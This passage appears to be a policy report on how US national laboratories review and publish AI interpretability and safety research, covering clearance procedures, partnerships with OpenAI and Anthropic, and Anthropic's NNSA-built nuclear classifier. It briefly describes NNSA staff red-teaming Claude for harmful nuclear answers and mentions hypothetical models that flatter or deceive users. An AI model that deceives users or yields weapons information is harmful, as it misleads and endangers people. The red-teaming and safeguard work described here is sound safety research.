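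Suppose a team takes 500 questions about nuclear physics from public textbooks to test language models. No single question is secret, but the selection might show which facts matter most for a weapon. If no classification guide covers such a list, the director of the Department's Office of Classification decides whether it is classified. The team couldn't avoid classification by publishing the questions in small batches, because the rules forbid splitting classified information into unclassified pieces.

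### A paper at Los Alamos

Suppose the paper describes a feature that makes Llama flatter its users. Templeton's *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (2021), an internal guide for one group of Los Alamos staff, gives the steps in RASSTI, the laboratory's review system:

1. The author uploads the paper and enters its title, its sponsor, where she plans to publish it and whether it contains anything patentable. She also names two reviewers and gives them a deadline.
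2. One of them, a derivative classifier, compares the paper with the government's classification guides.
3. The other, her line manager, reviews it too. The manager can't also act as the classifier.
4. The Classification Office reviews the paper and gives it a number for unlimited release.

The library at Los Alamos National Laboratory lists journal articles and conference papers among the documents that go through the same system.

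A derivative classifier must hold a Q clearance and pass a test every two years. Most are senior specialists in physical science or engineering. They are not allowed to review papers outside their expertise, so a safety team might struggle to find a classifier who can judge a paper about language models. The team should ask the laboratory to train someone from the computing staff as a classifier before the first paper is ready.

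A paper does not need to go through the Classification Office if Los Alamos has already designated its subject as unclassified. The team should find out early whether research on open-weight models qualifies, and ask for a designation if it doesn't.

An author who disagrees with a classification decision can discuss it with the classifier and then appeal to the Classification Office. If she still disagrees, she can submit a formal written challenge, which goes through NNSA to the Department's Office of Classification. She can also write to that office directly, and the rules forbid retaliation against her. This procedure covers only classification, so if her manager or sponsor objects for another reason, she has to settle it with them.

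Los Alamos also reviews papers with just one Los Alamos co-author, even if a university collaborator ran every experiment on her own campus. Some university researchers might hesitate to collaborate for that reason.

### The same paper at Berkeley Lab

Under Berkeley Lab's *Scientific and Technical Publications Authorship and Review* (2023), authors check their own papers for possible patents and for anything protected by a contract, export law or the rules on human subjects. They must also send them to the Publications Office, which according to Berkeley Lab checks for copyright and patent problems and helps make the work public.

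A division can add its own review, as long as the review is fair and doesn't unfairly limit scientific freedom. The policy has no appeal procedure, but an author could cite those conditions if a manager blocked her paper without a good reason.

Both laboratories must also follow the Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), the list of sensitive technologies that can delay the hiring of Chinese researchers. Topics are green, yellow or red. Green topics need no extra controls, and yellow topics may need some. A manuscript on a red topic carries a restricted marking until the laboratory approves its release, and the laboratory must tell the sponsor before publishing it.

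The latest revision, which took effect in April 2026, concentrated on AI. It helps a safety team because it counts interpretability, safety and attacks on models as fundamental AI research, and basic research of that kind is green. The public version omits the red topics, so an author who is unsure needs to ask. At Berkeley Lab, the division director makes the first decision and most research is unrestricted, according to the lab's *Research Data Security*.

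### Code, model weights and informal posts

Interpretability researchers often share a result as a blog post with some code, months before they write a paper. Sinkula's handbook and the library's advice give these rules for Los Alamos:

| What the researcher shares | Review |
|---|---|
| E-mail about administrative matters | None |
| E-mail with new technical results | Sometimes a classifier's review |
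| Draft for co-authors elsewhere | A classifier's review |
| Public web page | The same review as a paper |
| Code | A separate software process |

A public blog post would presumably count as a web page, so a Los Alamos researcher wouldn't save any time by writing one instead of a paper. A researcher at Berkeley Lab could probably check her own post and publish it the same afternoon, unless her division had stricter rules.

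Order 241.1C lets laboratories leave drafts and preliminary analyses out of the results they send to the Department's archive, but it doesn't exempt public posts from review.

Laboratories should submit software to the archive once it is stable, usable and documented, but it must first pass reviews for sensitivity and export control. They must also announce their software on a public site called DOE CODE, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Compliance Plan* (2025). They report major new versions to the archive but not minor bug fixes. This practice suits a physics code released yearly better than an interpretability tool that changes every week.

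The order has no separate category for model weights. A laboratory would probably treat a trained autoencoder as software or data. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, staff must put scientific datasets through the software release system before posting them on a public server, according to the laboratory's *Review and Release Large Datasets*. Livermore's autoencoder team promised to release its trained models, so it evidently expected approval.

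A model's training data can affect the decision. Under the risk matrix, a model that imitates data from a yellow topic is also yellow. An autoencoder trained on Llama's responses to ordinary web pages should be green, but one trained on sensitive biological data might not be.

Researchers on projects the Department funds must also plan how they will share and preserve their data. Few people would want to download terabytes of activations recorded from Llama, so a team could reasonably propose to share the text and code that produced them instead.

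### Counting back from a conference deadline

A search found no measured review times or published targets for either laboratory, and no staff accounts of how long approval takes. The closest figure comes from Berkeley Lab, which says inventors may wait up to five business days for access to the secure drive where they must report inventions on red topics.

The schedule below therefore uses assumed times for a conference deadline of Thursday 28 January 2027. For Los Alamos, it allows three working days for the classifier, two for the manager, five for the Classification Office, three for corrections and two to spare. It skips the public holiday on 18 January.

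| Step | Los Alamos | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Author finishes the paper | 5 January | 22 January |
| First review | Classifier, 6–8 January | Authors, 25 January |
| Second review | Line manager, 11–12 January | Division, 26 January |
| Third review | Classification Office, 13–20 January | None |
| Corrections | 21–25 January | 27 January |
| Spare days | 26–27 January | None |

The Los Alamos author has 12 fewer working days to run experiments than her colleague at Berkeley. If her subject were already designated as unclassified, she could submit her paper for review on 12 January. If each reviewer took twice as long, she would have to submit it by 18 December, or earlier if the laboratory closed over Christmas.

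A laboratory researcher may have more trouble after submitting a paper. Conference reviewers often ask for another experiment and give authors about a week to respond. If internal review takes ten working days, she can't get new results approved in time. She could ask the internal reviewers to keep time free that week, or include extra control experiments in the original paper so that they are already approved.

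Livermore's 38 recent conference papers suggest that these problems are manageable. The count leaves out any papers that missed a deadline or that researchers decided weren't worth the effort, but a weapons laboratory can clearly publish regularly in this field.

### What AI companies hold back

Some companies have become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Researchers there said they often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left partly because they thought the company was reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Both reports relied on unnamed staff, so the number of papers affected is unclear.

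AI companies have continued to publish interpretability research. In March 2025 Anthropic published a detailed study of how one of its Claude models plans rhymes and does arithmetic, and in May it released tools for similar work on open-weight models. Also in March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. In November OpenAI published a study of small models it had trained to be easier to interpret.

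These publications weaken the laboratories' claim to offer more freedom. Company researchers can publish negative results, including in informal posts. But none of this work did much harm to a product. A researcher who found that her employer's newest model often deceived users might find it harder to publish that result, because the people making the decision would also be trying to sell the model.

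A Los Alamos reviewer has no such product to protect. The laboratory's released documents carry a notice that it supports researchers' right to publish but doesn't endorse what they write or guarantee that it is correct. Its researchers could in principle criticise any open-weight model, unless an agreement with a company limited what they could publish. Outsiders could also download the model and repeat the experiments, which they can't do with most studies of a company's private model.

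No public disputes appear to have arisen in 2025 or 2026 over a laboratory blocking an interpretability paper. That is mildly reassuring, although an author whose paper was blocked might not say so publicly.

### Which topics would pass easily

The flattery paper should pass review easily at either laboratory, because anyone can download Llama and the method reveals nothing about weapons. A study of hurricane features in Argonne's weather model should be almost as easy to clear, provided the model's sponsor agrees.

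Biology research would take longer to review. The 2026 risk matrix rates tests of an AI system's scientific ability in biology green, but it rates tests of the system's biological risks yellow, along with automatic graders for those risk tests and safeguards against misuse that threatens national security. A yellow rating doesn't forbid publication, but Argonne's AuroraGPT team might need extra controls if it developed new tests for dangerous biological knowledge. The matrix deals with economic competition and deliberately leaves out the danger of misuse, so reviewers would have to consider separately whether a paper could help someone make a pathogen.

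For research on attacks against AI systems, the rating depends largely on whether anyone is using the system. A new attack on an open-weight model is likely to be green. A paper describing the exact defences of a system in use could be yellow or red. The Department compares this with airport security, where research on scanners is public but the settings at checkpoints are secret. If Oak Ridge's AI security center found a flaw in an agency's system, the agency would probably want to fix it before anyone published.

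Research on chatbots' knowledge of nuclear weapons would take the longest to review, and some results might never be published. Cleared staff are not allowed to tell uncleared people whether classified information in public sources is accurate. The same concern would probably apply to a chatbot's answers, since even a score of 80% would reveal something about their accuracy. A cleared physicist might not be able to share the score with an uncleared interpretability researcher on the same team, who would then be looking for features linked to correct answers without knowing which answers were correct.

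## Using company partnerships in place of in-house staff

A laboratory that can't hire twelve safety researchers could work with a company that already employs some. OpenAI and Anthropic both have agreements with the national laboratories. Through these agreements, laboratory staff have gained better tools and, in one case, helped design a company's safeguards. But the companies built the models and classifiers themselves, and none of the main partnerships appears to let laboratory researchers study a company model's internals and publish what they find.

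### What each kind of agreement commits the parties to

Laboratories and companies often announce a "partnership", a word with no fixed legal meaning. Their obligations depend on the type of agreement behind it.

| Agreement | What the laboratory provides | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | A statement of what it hopes to do | The same, and usually neither side owes money, staff or results |
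| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Staff, equipment or facilities, but no federal money for the company | Staff, equipment, money or a mixture |
| Strategic Partnership Project | The work | The full cost, usually in advance |
| Paid service | A fee | Access to a model on the company's terms |
| Staff exchange | A researcher on loan, or a place for a visitor | The same |

Suppose Argonne wants to find out why a company's chatbot flatters its users. If the two sign only a memorandum, the company can drop the project at any time without breaking a promise. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), they would agree on a plan of work, and the Department of Energy would have to approve the agreement. The company might lend a researcher and share the model's activations, while Argonne assigned two of its own staff.

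Federal law allows the parties to a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. These agreements also usually let each side review the other's papers before publication. Argonne should therefore settle what it may publish before the work starts, while it still has bargaining power.

In a Strategic Partnership Project, the company would pay Argonne to do the study. Two researchers for six months would cost about $480,000 at the Fermilab rates used earlier. The company would choose the question, and Argonne would still have to show that a commercial testing firm couldn't do the work as well.

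Paid services are the simplest to arrange. Berkeley Lab offers its staff Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, according to its *Cloud Provider Terms of Service*. Staff must follow the AI company's terms as well as the cloud provider's, and can't use the service for certain sensitive government information.

A staff exchange could be the most helpful kind of partnership for a safety team. A company interpretability researcher who spent six months at Argonne could teach its engineers to recognise misleading features, the skill they most lack. The company would normally keep paying her. But it would have to spare someone it had worked hard to recruit, and she would probably need its permission to publish anything about its models.

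### OpenAI models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats.

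OpenAI trained the model that the laboratories' scientists use. Because it runs on a government machine, they can ask it classified questions that they could not enter into an ordinary chatbot.

The arrangement also puts a company's model unusually close to researchers who might want to study it. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentions permission to examine the parameters or record activations, and an interpretability researcher considering a job at Los Alamos should ask about both. If OpenAI agreed, she could study the internals of a closed model there, which she couldn't do at Argonne with its open-weight models. She would need a clearance to use the machine, though, and might not be able to publish her results.

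Los Alamos also says that it had worked with OpenAI on earlier projects that improved AI safety and assessed the models' reasoning, and that its staff use OpenAI models in hundreds of applications. It reports no research results from o3 on Venado. Some results may be classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the model has helped.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024. An official involved in the tests described them as a national security imperative, because an AI model might produce dangerous nuclear or radiological information (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). For a year, NNSA staff tried to get harmful answers out of Claude in a secure environment. The two organisations then developed a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. Anthropic describes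 four steps:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept secrets out of the list so that Anthropic's staff could see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements.

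The artificial prompts let the two work together even though NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic was already running it on a share of Claude's traffic when it announced the classifier in August 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)).

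This is the best example of a successful partnership. Weapons experts improved the safeguards on a widely used product without having to train a model, and Anthropic could hardly have written the list alone. But Anthropic did the machine learning, published the results, and judged for itself how well the classifier worked on real conversations.

### The testing session and the Genesis Mission Consortium

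In February 2025 more than 1,000 laboratory scientists tried models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said beforehand that they would test Claude on real problems from their own fields, including searching the literature, planning experiments and analysing results. Its announcement therefore contains no findings.

Scientists learn from a session like this which tools are worth having, and companies learn where their models fail. Such sessions help interpretability research much less, because the scientists see only the models' answers.

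The Genesis Mission Consortium is meant to connect the laboratories with companies, universities, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. The Department of Energy plans working groups on five subjects: data, computing, robotics, workforce training, and building and validating AI models. Its description of the consortium lists no members, terms or results. For now the consortium looks most useful as a way to meet partners. A laboratory could also use the validation group to press for standard terms on access to model internals, which it would struggle to negotiate alone.

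### Which of the team's needs a company can meet

| What the team needs | Can a partnership supply it? |
|---|---|
| Coding and research tools | Yes, usually by subscription |
| Advice on methods | Yes, while the company can spare someone |
| Computing | Sometimes, but the laboratories already have a lot |
| A company model's parameters or activations | Only if the company agrees |
| Researchers who choose their own questions | No |
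| Freedom to criticise the partner | Only if the agreement protects it |

Company tools could reduce the number of engineers a laboratory needs. Suppose the team has eight engineers and four researchers who design the experiments and judge the results. If the tools did a quarter of the engineering, six engineers would be enough, which would save about $965,000 a year at the rates given earlier. The laboratory would still have to find the four researchers, who are much harder to recruit.

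Security is one reason it is difficult to get access to model internals. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by a research intern at the think tank, warns that unreleased model weights are a prime target for foreign spies and that every extra partner gives spies another way to reach them. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse to share its weights, though it may also have less legitimate ones.

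The company could instead keep the model on its own computers and run experiments on request. An Argonne researcher might ask the company to switch off one feature and return the model's answers to 200 questions. She could learn a good deal without having access to the model's parameters. But the company would see which hypotheses she was testing, and it could stop running the experiments if it disliked the direction of her research.

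CSIS notes that a 2025 law gave the Department $150 million to develop AI models with industry through the laboratories. Like the Genesis Mission, that programme is about using AI for science rather than AI safety research.

### The directors' case for closer ties

The directors of Livermore and Los Alamos, Kimberly Budil and Thomas Mason, defended closer partnerships at an event that OpenAI published as *Building the Future of AI* (2026). Budil said laboratories used to treat companies as either suppliers or customers for their inventions. She sees the leading AI companies as peers, more like university partners, and said her best researchers want to work with them.

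Mason said that after the Second World War, the government had developed technologies such as nuclear power and radar and had to work out how companies could use them. With AI, he said, companies now have the technology and the government has to work out how to benefit from it. He also pointed out that nobody sells nuclear weapons commercially, so the laboratories can't expect industry to build all the tools they need.

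These are good arguments for using company models in weapons research or materials science, but they are weaker for a team whose job is to find faults in those models. Budil complained that laboratories spend all their time worrying about conflicts of interest and fairness, and called that approach "just dumb in this environment". But the same rules help a safety team, because a laboratory's assessment of a model is more credible if the developer isn't also supplying its tools at a discount.

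A conflict of interest can arise even when everyone acts honestly. If Livermore's scientists relied on a company's model every day, a manager might hesitate to publish a harsh evaluation of it just before the contract came up for renewal. The laboratory could reduce this pressure by keeping the safety team's budget separate from software contracts and by using several companies' models. Budil favors working with many companies on different problems. The agreement could also give the company 30 days to remove trade secrets from a paper, without letting it block publication.

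Partnerships can also make poaching easier. A company that works with a laboratory for a year learns which of the laboratory's researchers are good, and those researchers learn what it would be like to work at the company. Budil said some people in her audience had moved from the laboratories to the private sector. She welcomed such moves but said she also needed people to stay, and suggested letting staff go back and forth between the two.

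Staff exchanges might satisfy some researchers who would otherwise resign to work on a company's models. Others would use them to get a job at the company. The laboratory can't easily prevent that, since an agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can break antitrust law. Borrowing company researchers would be safer than lending its own, at least until the team has enough people to manage if one leaves.

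### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it.

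Several laboratories were using Claude at the time. Anthropic had announced an expansion to all of Livermore's roughly 10,000 staff. Berkeley Lab was also using Claude (Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026)), and FedScoop reported that Idaho was piloting it for coding.

The laboratories had to respond within days. On 3 March, Berkeley Lab directed its staff to new guidance on Claude "in light of recent federal direction" (Van Every, 2026, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*). An NNSA spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The Department did not answer questions about its plans for phasing out Claude, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

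On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the President's order and Hegseth's designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) was to take effect after seven days unless a higher court intervened, and it left agencies free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. The order bound the Department of Energy, among other agencies, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. In July, Berkeley Lab's terms of service still covered Claude.

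The dispute therefore caused reviews and uncertainty at the laboratories, but there is no clear public evidence that it stopped any research. It isn't known whether Livermore's staff temporarily lost access or whether work on the nuclear classifier paused.

Later rulings did little to settle the matter. In August the California judge found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Four weeks later Anthropic lost a challenge to its designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The law firm A&O Shearman had explained in the spring that the government designated the company under two separate laws, and that Anthropic was challenging the designations in different courts. Both outcomes may therefore stand.

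In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the designation covers only work done directly under Defense Department contracts. If he is right, it would barely affect open research at Berkeley, but Livermore, which does some work for the military, would have to keep Claude out of those projects.

On 12 June the Commerce Department separately barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. The ban lasted several weeks, and when it ended Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday. During the ban, a team at Argonne with several noncitizens would have had to stop any study of those models.

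### How much a broken agreement would cost

Losing a coding assistant is usually a minor inconvenience. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had easily switched to other companies' tools. The State Department had built its chatbot on several companies' models, so it could remove Claude without shutting the chatbot down.

Losing the model under study would be much worse. If a team had spent a year mapping the features inside Claude, it couldn't use the map on an OpenAI model, because each model forms its own features. The team could reuse its methods but would have to repeat most of the measurements. A company could cause the same damage without any political dispute, by retiring the version the team was using or deciding that outside access had become too risky.

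A laboratory that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever the developer does later. It therefore makes sense to base the team's main research on open-weight models and treat access to a company's model as a bonus. A dozen researchers could then finish their work even if a partnership ended halfway through their three years.

### The staff needed to judge a partner's claims

Mason joked at the OpenAI event that companies approach the laboratory every day offering to solve its problems, and that it has to figure out "which one of them are not lying". The laboratory needs someone on staff who can judge companies' claims about machine learning, even when the companies are honest.

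Anthropic's classifier is a good example. Anthropic reported that 96.2% of the labels in its test were correct. Since the classifier raised no false alarms and missed 5.2% of the weapons queries, anyone can work out how many of the prompts were about weapons:

1 − 0.052 × share of weapons queries = 0.962

About 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The share would be tiny among real conversations, so false alarms matter far more in use than in the test. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

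If the true false-alarm rate were 1% and ten out of 10,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Anthropic reported false alarms in real use, when people discussed news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Even with this openness, a laboratory with only nuclear physicists on the project might have taken "96% accuracy" at face value.

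There is no official minimum for this kind of expertise. Four people would be a reasonable one:

- two researchers who can design experiments on language models and spot missing controls
- an engineer who can run large models and repeat a partner's tests without its help
- a specialist in the subject, such as a weapons physicist, who knows the right answers.

The second researcher is there in case the first leaves. At 25% yearly attrition, a single researcher has a 42% chance of staying for three years. With two researchers, the chance that at least one stays that long is 67%, or 95% if yearly attrition is 8%.

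Four people paid $185,000 each would cost about $1.9 million a year at the rates used earlier. Livermore could probably find them among its existing staff, because four of its researchers have worked on papers about model internals. Argonne has the engineers and could fill one of the research posts through a joint appointment.

Before signing a large agreement, the laboratory could have the four write tests the company hasn't seen and run them on both the company's model and an open-weight one. If they can't explain why the results differ from the company's figures, the laboratory isn't ready to rely on those figures.
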